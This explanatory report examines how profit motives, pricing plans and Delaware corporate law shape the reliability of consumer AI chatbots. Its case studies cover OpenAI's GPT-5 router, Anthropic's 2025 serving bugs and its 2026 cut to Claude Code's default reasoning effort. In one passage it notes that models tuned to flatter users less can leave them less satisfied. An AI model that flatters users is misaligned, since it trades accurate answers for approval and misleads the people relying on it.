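# How profit motives and corporate boards shape the reliability of consumer AI services

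## Who runs consumer AI services, and what would make them reliable?

A consumer AI service lets members of the public make requests to an AI model in ordinary language and get answers, usually in a conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece is likely to come next. The company that runs the service also writes instructions for the model, sets price plans and usage limits, and designs the screen, and each of these choices can change what the user reads.

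OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly one in twelve paid (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

Most consumer requests to ChatGPT have nothing to do with work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work accounted for 51.6% of these requests in July 2024 and 32.2% in September 2026, based on data OpenAI released in October. Since March 2025 the largest topic has been what OpenAI labels "practical guidance", which roughly means advice. The figures come from an automated classifier that sorted a million messages a month, and they understate business use because OpenAI left out its enterprise accounts.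 Bad advice is often harder to spot than a bad email draft, which is one reason the reliability of these services matters more than it did when people mainly used them for drafting.

### What happens to one question

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. A sound answer is that it depends on which tablets he takes. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make several common blood-pressure drugs less effective, and with some of them it can damage the kidneys, so he should say what he takes or ask a pharmacist. Whether he gets that answer depends partly on choices the company made months before he asked.

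The company makes its earliest choices in pretraining, when it runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the model better at predicting what comes next. The company chooses which text to collect or license, what to filter out and when to stop. The model learns from the drug leaflets and forum posts in that text, including their mistakes, but not from anything published after the cut-off date.

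After pretraining, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. The company therefore adds preference training, in which people, or a model imitating them, rate alternative answers, and the company trains the model towards the highly rated ones. The company chooses the raters and decides what they are told to reward. If raters mark down "it depends" as unhelpful, the model becomes more likely to answer with a plain yes.

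When he presses enter, the service combines his question with the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. The instructions might be to keep answers short, search the web on medical questions, or suggest seeing a doctor.

Companies run several models, from small and cheap to large and expensive. Which one answers the question can depend on the man's price plan, how difficult the question looks or how busy the servers are. The amount of computing effort is a separate setting. Current models can work through intermediate steps and look things up before they answer, but every step costs the company money. With little effort, the model may answer as it would for the average person with a headache, without considering the tablets.

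Designers then decide whether the man sees links to sources, how prominent the warning about errors is, and whether the screen offers him a follow-up question or an advertisement. If he asks again a month later, he may get a different answer because the company has since replaced the model or rewritten the system prompt. Companies commonly try such updates on a fraction of users first and keep the version that scores better. They choose what to score, which might be the rate of correct answers or might equally be an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use the product, such as daily returns or length of conversation.

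### Where the money comes from

Consumer AI companies earn money mainly from subscriptions, advertising, contracts with businesses, and usage fees. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for better models or higher limits. Advertisers pay to appear beside conversations on the cheaper plans; Rijo notes that ChatGPT shows ads to users of its Free plan and its low-priced Go plan. Businesses buy accounts for their staff. Usage fees come mostly from software developers, who connect their own products to the model and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes.

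OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Just over half of it came from business customers, as Blake reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, which is recent sales scaled up to twelve months (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That number followed a Cyber Monday spike, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. Advertising is therefore still a small part of the business, at between 4% and 6% of total sales of about $50 billion a year.

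So the typical ChatGPT user pays nothing and brings in very little, while their questions cost the company money to answer. Even the higher advertising figure, spread over the about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, comes to less than $3 per person per year. The company still has reasons to serve them, because some will subscribe later, some will bring the product to work, and the advertising business may grow.

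Anthropic is now the larger of the two by reported revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at $16.96 billion, though that figure includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

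Much of the spending goes on compute, the chips and data centres used to train models and answer questions. Companies reserve it years ahead. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count for investors, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. At their recent pace of sales, these contracts equal between fourteen and fifteen years of revenue for OpenAI and about ten for Anthropic.

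Part of those sums may never fall due, because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value and includes optional amounts up to a cap. Both companies are also growing so fast that today's revenue is a poor guide to what they will earn over the life of the contracts. Still, AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic can leave those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to repair it. The cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts are not public.

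OpenAI's compute plans have also grown, from the $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in July, as Stan reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Over the same months, however, its forecast of the cash it would burn fell to $278 billion.

A software company with few commitments can wait out a slow quarter, but one that owes fixed minimum payments of this size needs its revenue to keep rising or investors to keep covering the difference. OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months before, and its quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Compute is also scarce within the company, so answering a free user's question about ibuprofen more carefully uses chips that could serve a paying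 customer or train the next model.

We can't tell from this whether financial pressure raises or lowers quality. A company short of revenue might put less effort into free answers, or it might work harder on accuracy to win business contracts.

### Who decides

Formal control runs from investors through the board and managers to product teams. Investors supply the money and, where their shares carry votes, elect the directors. Directors, who owe legal duties to the corporation and its stockholders, appoint the chief executive and approve the largest commitments. The chief executive and managers turn the board's plans into budgets and targets, which product teams turn into system prompts, default models and screen designs. Boards discuss revenue and growth but hardly ever discuss specific answers, such as what a chatbot tells people about ibuprofen. By the time the revenue and growth goals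 reach a product team, they have usually become a metric the team can change within a few weeks.

Investors can hear directly from the people in charge of a product. Dina notes that OpenAI's president, its finance chief and the product leader Thibault Sottiaux presented the company's third-quarter results to investors in November.

The investors who fund a company also don't always control it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got little say over the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed for the sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term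 Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to give people without a financial stake a role in choosing directors. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left. If that reading is right, public stockholders influence Anthropic mainly by buying and selling shares, which moves the share price and so the cost of raising more money.

Anthropic's founders are also under less immediate strain than the compute contracts suggest. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion in hand before the share sale, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. OpenAI remains private. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off listing until 2027, so it has to satisfy fewer investors, but more often. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, the chatbot is one product among many, and its managers also have to think about search, office software or social networks.

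Users have no place in this chain. They can leave, complain or rate an answer, and the company may treat these actions as data.

### What "reliable" means

Reliability is how often a service gives correct, complete and consistent answers for a given kind of task, and whether it signals when it may be wrong. A service can be dependable on French grammar and poor on drug interactions, so a single score for "how reliable ChatGPT is" would not be much help to someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together.

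In this definition, accuracy means that answers are right and leave out nothing that matters. "Ibuprofen relieves headaches" is true but, for this man, dangerously incomplete. Consistency means that the substance of an answer stays the same from day to day and however the question is worded. Honesty about limits means that the service tells the user what it doesn't know or hasn't done, such as looking up the current leaflet.

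Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Confidence here can be what the service states or what the user perceives. In symbols, a service is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(answer is correct | confidence is p) = p.

Of the answers a chatbot gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Chatbots mostly express confidence in words and tone, which makes this harder to measure, but answers given with "certainly" should still be wrong much less often than answers given with "possibly".

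A service can do well on one of these and badly on another. Take two invented services, each answering the same 1,000 questions about drug interactions:

| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 900 | 800 |
| Answers marked "unsure, please check" | 0 | 250 |
| Correct among the marked answers | – | 70 |
| Wrong answers with no warning | 100 | 20 |

Service A is more accurate. It is also badly calibrated, since it sounds equally sure of all 1,000 answers and is wrong in 100 of them. When B sounds sure it is right 730 times out of 750, or about 97%. Someone who checks every marked answer with a pharmacist will be misled 100 times by A and 20 times by B. The price is 250 trips to the pharmacist, 70 of them unnecessary, and it's easy to imagine many customers preferring A. (Consistency is different again. If A gives everybody the same wrong answer about ibuprofen, it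 is perfectly consistent.)

Over-trust means believing a system is more reliable than it is, and overreliance means acting on its output when it is wrong. Someone who thinks A is right 99% of the time over-trusts it, even on a day when all its answers happen to be correct. Someone who takes the tablet after one of A's 100 wrong answers has overrelied on A, whatever they believed about its reliability.

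People who trust a chatbot too much often rely on it too much, but not always. Someone who overrates a chatbot may still read the medicine leaflet out of habit, while someone who is rightly sceptical may follow its answer because it's two in the morning and the pharmacy is shut. Better information about error rates addresses over-trust, but may do little for the second person.

### Why a service gives wrong answers

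Suppose the chatbot tells the man that ibuprofen is fine. There are three kinds of explanation.

A failure may come from a limit of the technology, if no available model or method would have dependably avoided it, however much the company spent. It may be a mistake that the company gains nothing from, such as a faulty update or an error in the system prompt. Or it may come from a commercial choice, if the company passed over a more reliable option because another was cheaper or sold better.

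Only the last of these is evidence about incentives, since university laboratories and charities also release buggy software and build models that make things up. The distinction is easy to forget because the wrong answer looks the same on the screen in all three cases, and because people may be tempted to blame the profit motive for every failure of a profit-seeking company.

Evidence that revenue explains a failure should show that a better option existed at the time, that the company knew about it, and that the option it chose earned or saved money. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a better option existed. If the paid version of a service answers the ibuprofen question correctly and the free version doesn't, the company has the technology to answer it. Establishing the other two points usually takes internal documents, a court case or the company's own account of what went wrong.

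A choice that serves revenue can also benefit users. A smaller model may make a free plan possible, and a free service that is right 90% of the time can be useful to someone who understands that figure.

A failure can also move from one category to another over time. A bug starts as a mistake, but it becomes a choice if the company finds it, works out that fixing it would reduce use of the product, and leaves it in place. Limits can also result from choices, since what no model can do this year may depend on what companies decided to research two years ago. What a company does after it learns of a failure is therefore often better evidence of its incentives than the failure itself.

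## When does profit reward reliability, and when does it reward lower quality?

A company gains from giving better answers only if someone who pays it, or might one day, can tell that they are better. Economists worked out most of the consequences between 1970 and 1991 by studying used cars, repairs and schoolteachers, and much of their work also applies to chatbots.

### What buyers can see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which only the sellers know how good each car is. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at $1 per unit of quality, and buyers value it at $1.50 per unit. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, yet no cars are sold. At a price of $1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 75 cents to a buyer, who won't pay $1 for it. Lowering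 the price doesn't help, because at any price p the average car on offer is worth only ¾p to a buyer.

The market for chatbots hasn't collapsed like this, partly because the sellers are few and well known. Akerlof listed brand names among his remedies, along with guarantees and professional licences. A disappointed customer can punish a brand by not buying it again. But his explanation of why quality falls still applies. When buyers judge a product by the reputation of the whole market, a seller who improves shares the benefit with its competitors. Someone who believes that "chatbots make things up" will discount answers from reliable and unreliable chatbots alike, so a company that pays to make its chatbot more reliable gets only part of the return.

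Economists also sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which people can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using it. For instance, after a repair, a car owner can see that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

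In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the argument that credence goods are a problem because the expert who diagnoses the fault also sells the remedy. Darby and Karni concluded that sellers would keep overprescribing even in a competitive market. Chiu and Karni cite a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives.

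Whether a chatbot's answer is an experience good or a credence good depends on the question. A recipe is an experience good, and so is much computer code, because bad code often fails visibly. The answer about ibuprofen is a credence good. If the chatbot wrongly tells the man with high blood pressure that ibuprofen is fine, his headache still goes away and he probably won't trace any harm back to the answer, so he may well be pleased with it.

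Chatbot services also handle both diagnosis and remedy, since they estimate how hard a question is and then supply the computing to answer it. Whether the company gains by doing too much or too little depends on the price plan. A garage that charges for each repair gains by doing too much, and so does an AI company that charges by the amount of text. Under a free plan or a flat subscription, the company gains by doing too little, because each extra step of reasoning costs it money and brings in nothing directly. Most consumers are on these plans.

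### What managers can measure

A company that wants reliable answers still has to get its staff to produce them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expect to shift teachers' effort from curiosity and good writing to the tested skills. A factory worker paid by the piece may likewise make more pieces but of worse quality. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus in these cases, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

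An AI company can see response times, computing costs and the number of users who return each day on a dashboard within hours. Finding out whether ten thousand people got complete answers about their medicines takes longer, because someone qualified has to check. A manager who rewards speed and growth will probably get both, partly because staff put less effort into checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. By that reasoning, the pay of people who check answers for errors should not depend on growth figures.

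### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep a promise of high quality if no court could enforce it. They assumed that customers discover the quality after buying and tell one another, so a firm that cheats loses all its future high-quality sales. Even then, the firm keeps its promise only if its price is far enough above its costs that the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

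Let H be the firm's profit per year from honest trade, C its profit in a year of cheating, and r the interest rate. The firm stays honest if

C / H < (1 + r) / r.

At 5% interest, cheating would have to bring in 21 times a normal year's profit to be worthwhile, which makes reputation look like a very strong force.

Credence goods break the assumption that customers find out. Suppose they discover the cheating in any given year only with probability d. The condition then becomes

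C / H < 1 + d / r.

If discovery is certain (d = 1), this gives 21 again, but if the chance of discovery is 1%, it gives 1.2. In the second case, the firm would gain by cheating whenever cheating raised its yearly profit by more than a fifth. AI companies rarely promise a particular amount of computing per answer, so "cheating" is often too strong a word for what they do, but the same arithmetic applies.

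Klein and Leffler's bond also requires the company to profit from the customer. When a free user leaves, the company loses little more than the chance to earn from that person later. But Klein and Leffler also found that investments a firm cannot recover help keep it to its promises. The long compute contracts are commitments of this kind. They pay off only if customers keep coming for years, so a company that signs them has more to lose from a bad reputation.

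### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A company can switch to a cheaper model that saves 0.5 cents per answer and adds 1 percentage point of errors. Each error that a user notices costs the company $3 in cancelled subscriptions, refunds and complaints. If users notice 10% of the added errors, the expected loss per answer is

0.01 × 0.10 × $3 = 0.3 cents,

so the switch pays. If they notice 30%, the loss is 0.9 cents and the switch doesn't pay. The break-even point is one error in six.

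The $3 matters as much as the share of errors noticed, and it varies a lot between customers:

| Customer | Added errors noticed | Cost to the company of each | Expected loss per answer | Effect on profit per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber, hard questions | 10% | $3 | 0.3 cents | +0.2 cents |
| Subscriber, easier questions | 30% | $3 | 0.9 cents | −0.4 cents |
| Free user | 30% | $0.30 | 0.09 cents | +0.41 cents |
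| Business with a large contract | 10% | $100 | 10 cents | −9.5 cents |

For the free user, the switch would pay even if people noticed every single error.

The company's calculation leaves out the harm to users. Suppose each added error does $1 of harm on average to the person who receives it, in wasted time, money or health. Across a billion answers to subscribers who notice 10% of the errors, the company gains $2 million and its users lose $10 million. The calculation counts only the errors users notice, which are less harmful because people who notice a mistake usually don't act on it. Liability could make the company count some of the others. Links to sources and clear warnings help users notice errors, so adding them makes it more expensive for the company to cut corners.

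In practice a company knows the saving to a fraction of a cent and can only guess at the other numbers.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT, a program that sends each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it required and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router using data on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. Only the last signal measures reliability directly. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller "mini" model. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a way to deal with a confusing list of models.

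Users complained almost at once. In a statement the next day, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Altman said that the switch had broken for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. OpenAI gained nothing from this error. Some of the disappointment may not have been about quality, since Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes how far the company's leaders had raised expectations beforehand.

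The router gave many people more computing than they had previously chosen for themselves. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to WIRED figures that The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed. The Decoder also reported that some users suspected the router existed to steer costly requests towards cheaper models, but the rise in usage suggests otherwise, at least for the first months.

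In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing a switch to more careful models partway through sensitive or emotional conversations. It explained the switch only after what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called "strong reactions" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The lack of notice had no obvious connection to saving money.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan to reasoning, and made GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder puts more weight on demand. It says that reasoning can take minutes, that most people don't want to wait, and that a source had told WIRED that automatic switching reduced the number of daily users.

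Both explanations are plausible and compatible, because the change saved computing and shortened the wait. The change also nearly meets the tests for a commercial choice. OpenAI had been running a more careful option for these same users for four months, and it knew that option's value, having said at launch that the router would apply reasoning "when the response would benefit from it". The loss to free users may still have been small, because GPT-5.2 Instant was newer than the fast model it replaced, and a careful answer doesn't help someone who has given up waiting for it. But users notice a delay and mostly can't see the errors it prevents, so their impatience is poor evidence that they would choose the faster answer if they knew about those errors.

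The broken switch in August had been obvious within a day, but users could learn about the change only from the release notes, where WIRED spotted it, or from the news.

### Anthropic's faulty answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, a growing number of people complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or busy servers, and traced the complaints to three bugs.

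The most widespread problem was a routing error. Starting on August 5, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

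The remaining bugs appeared in late August on servers with Google's TPU chips. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Both involved shortcuts that made the software run faster, so cost was an indirect factor, but there is no sign that Anthropic knowingly gave up quality. Anthropic denies doing so, though it has the most to lose from admitting it. Still, a deliberate attempt to save money would be unlikely to produce stray Thai characters. Anthropic later replaced one of the shortcuts with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

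Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its benchmark scores hardly moved, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User reports led the company to investigate in late August. It started deploying a fix for the routing error on September 4, a month after the error first appeared, and finished on its own platforms by September 16. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) also mentions an earlier fault that affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours. Anthropic confirmed the problem to users through notices on its *Model output quality* (2025) page in September and then in the post-mortem.

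The bugs were errors, but how much a company spends on catching such errors is a commercial choice. Anthropic could measure the speed of its servers far better than the quality of its answers, the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Lower effort in Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's next post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes how the company deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026. Anthropic said that at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used up subscribers' allowances faster. On most tasks in the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product.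 Users soon complained that the tool had become less intelligent. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on April 7.

Anthropic says it chose medium effort as the default because of speed and usage allowances. Subscribers pay a fixed price, so the choice presumably saved the company money too, but nothing it has published shows that this drove the decision. Its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is fair if "model" means the model itself, which stayed the same, but Anthropic knew the default service was a little worse. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change. This suggests that a default effectively decides the setting for most people, even programmers who have been told about it.

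Two other changes added to the confusion. On March 26, Anthropic released a feature meant to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after an hour's break, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had done what it did. This also seems to have used up allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

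InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and for what. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as modest compensation and credited the users who posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Programmers are unusually good at providing such examples because they can usually see when their work fails. If a company reduced the effort behind medical answers by the same amount, it would probably receive far fewer complaints.

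Changes after launch can also improve a service. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with one it described as more accurate, and let paying users keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

### How outsiders detect a changed model

The simplest way to find out which model wrote an answer is to look at the label. After the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI let users see this by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. But users have to trust the company to label answers honestly, and a label usually doesn't show whether the system prompt or the amount of effort has changed. Release notes can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention that a default setting may give some paying users GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Few readers could tell from this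 whether their answers will get better or worse.

Testers can learn more by asking a fixed set of questions with known answers at regular intervals and comparing the scores, but small changes take many questions to detect. Suppose a service is wrong 10% of the time and a cheaper model raises this to 11%, as in the worked example. A tester needs about 15,000 answers from before the change and 15,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Someone who asks ten questions a day would need eight years to collect that many, and would have to know which answers were wrong. Detecting a jump from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 answers before the change and 200 after.

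Testers can also send the same questions to the same model through different suppliers. In 2025 this could have helped locate Anthropic's routing error, which affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. If a model's weights are public, testers can run their own copy and check whether a supplier's answers follow the same statistical pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reference copy of the model behind ChatGPT, so testers have to save its answers and compare them with later ones.

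A pair of screenshots proves very little because models generate words partly at random, and with one of Anthropic's bugs the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

### Buyers who can test

Profit often rewards reliability when the customers are businesses, which bring in just over half of OpenAI's revenue. An insurer choosing a model to sort claims can run 5,000 old claims with known outcomes through two rival models and count the mistakes. If it connects to the models through their programming interfaces, switching suppliers may take little more than changing a few lines of code and repeating the tests, so a supplier that quietly cuts quality risks losing the whole contract. Independent testers make the comparison easier. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports test scores alongside the cost of running one of the tests: $1,294 for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, $1,498 for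 Claude Opus 4.5 and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro.

There is good evidence that this pressure works. On December 1, 2025, soon after Google launched Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to delay plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a source of income, and work on improving the models because a rival's product was better. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Model as Race With Google Heats Up* (2025) said the release came weeks after Gemini 3 had put the company on the defensive. Reputation also matters to Anthropic. After the bugs of 2025, Willison wrote that its reputation for serving models reliably had taken "a notable hit", and he praised the company for publishing so much detail.

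On the same day, December 11, a release note ended automatic reasoning for free users. Competition had pushed OpenAI to improve its best model, which independent testers score, but the company chose speed at the cheap end of its range. Published scores often come from settings that most consumers never use. In a note to its GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models at high effort, the upper bound of what someone might experience in ChatGPT.

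Consumers benefit from the testing that businesses do because both groups often use the same underlying models. When a company trains a model to make fewer things up for its business customers, the chatbot usually improves as well. Consumers benefit less when the company changes the product around the model. For example, none of the Claude Code changes in 2026 affected developers who used Anthropic's programming interface directly.

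Consumers can also switch, usually within minutes and for free. But people who can't tell which of two medical answers is right will choose between chatbots on speed, price or tone, so competition will reward those qualities. OpenAI conceded in the same launch post that making a model flatter people less can reduce their satisfaction. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment with credence goods by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, competition among sellers lowered prices but didn't by itself get buyers the right treatment. Making sellers liable for insufficient treatment helped a great deal.

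Careful buyers protect other buyers most when the seller can't tell careful buyers from the rest, because it then has to treat every customer as someone who might check. The surgeons in Ticino presumably knew which of their patients were doctors. An AI company doesn't know who will check an answer about ibuprofen, but it knows who is on the free plan and who has a contract, and it can give each group a different default model and effort level.

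## Whom must an AI company's directors serve?

If a company gives free users a weaker default model than its business customers, its directors have the power to overrule that decision. Whether the law requires or even allows them to do so depends on whom they must serve. Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Google's parent Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever their offices are.

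Directors of a Delaware corporation owe a fiduciary duty to the corporation and its stockholders, which means the law requires them to act loyally and carefully for the benefit of both. Loyalty means not putting their own interests first, and care means informing themselves before they decide. A customer who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen has a contract with the company and may be able to sue it if a bad answer injures him, but its directors owe him no fiduciary duty.

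### Does the law force directors to maximise profit?

People who believe that directors must put shareholders first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had far more cash than it needed. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of his cars, and he said publicly that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and were building a rival car company, sued. The court ordered Ford to pay out about $19 million, holding that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But it let him build the plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

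Delaware's best-known counterpart is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a classified advertising website, charged for very few of its ads. eBay owned 28% of the company. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned the rest. They adopted measures that weakened eBay's position, and defended these measures as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture after their deaths. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck down the most important ones. It held that people who choose to run a company as a for-profit corporation can't openly reject the goal of making it more valuable for its stockholders. The court didn't order Craigslist to charge for more ads, and eBay hadn't asked it to.

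Both cases involved controlling owners who more or less admitted that other stockholders' returns came second. Directors who say that a decision will benefit the company in the long run are in a much stronger position, because under the business judgment rule courts don't second-guess directors who decide in good faith, informed and without a conflict of interest. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court dismissed a suit over the Chicago Cubs president's refusal to install lights for night games, even though he was said to care more about the neighbourhood than about ticket sales. The judges themselves supplied a business reason, which was that a worse neighbourhood might eventually keep fans away.

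Suppose an AI company's board approves $20 million a year for pharmacists to check its chatbot's answers about medicines. If this lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion scandal from 2% to 1%, it saves an expected $50 million a year. The directors could justify the spending without this calculation, as long as they had looked into the matter and honestly believed that safer answers would protect the company's reputation.

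The law lets directors pay for reliability but hardly ever requires them to. The rule would also protect a board that rejected the same proposal as too expensive, and presumably one that approved OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to make its cheapest current model the default for free users.

The sale of a company is an exception. Since *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who decide to sell control for cash have had to seek the best price. A bidder's better safety record would not justify accepting a lower bid.

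The claim that the law forces directors to maximise profit is mostly wrong, although many directors behave as if it were true. Much of the pressure to do so comes from outside the law. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) cite earlier work on two incentives: investors appoint the directors, and companies often tie directors' pay to the share price. A director who spends heavily on something investors can't see is more likely to be voted out than successfully sued.

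### What a board may not ignore

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but it is less help to directors who never considered a problem. They may instead face a claim under the oversight duty, which requires directors to set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks. The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments after its staff made illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, but warned that this might be the hardest claim in corporate law to win. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court set the test courts still use. Directors breach the duty if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports.

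For years, courts dismissed almost every such suit at the start. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. A stockholder used his right to inspect company records and found that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes contained no record of them. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream, and that a board that had made no effort to stay informed about it could have acted in bad faith.

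In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The stockholders pointed out that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Victims' families received nothing from the settlement, because such a suit belongs to the corporation.

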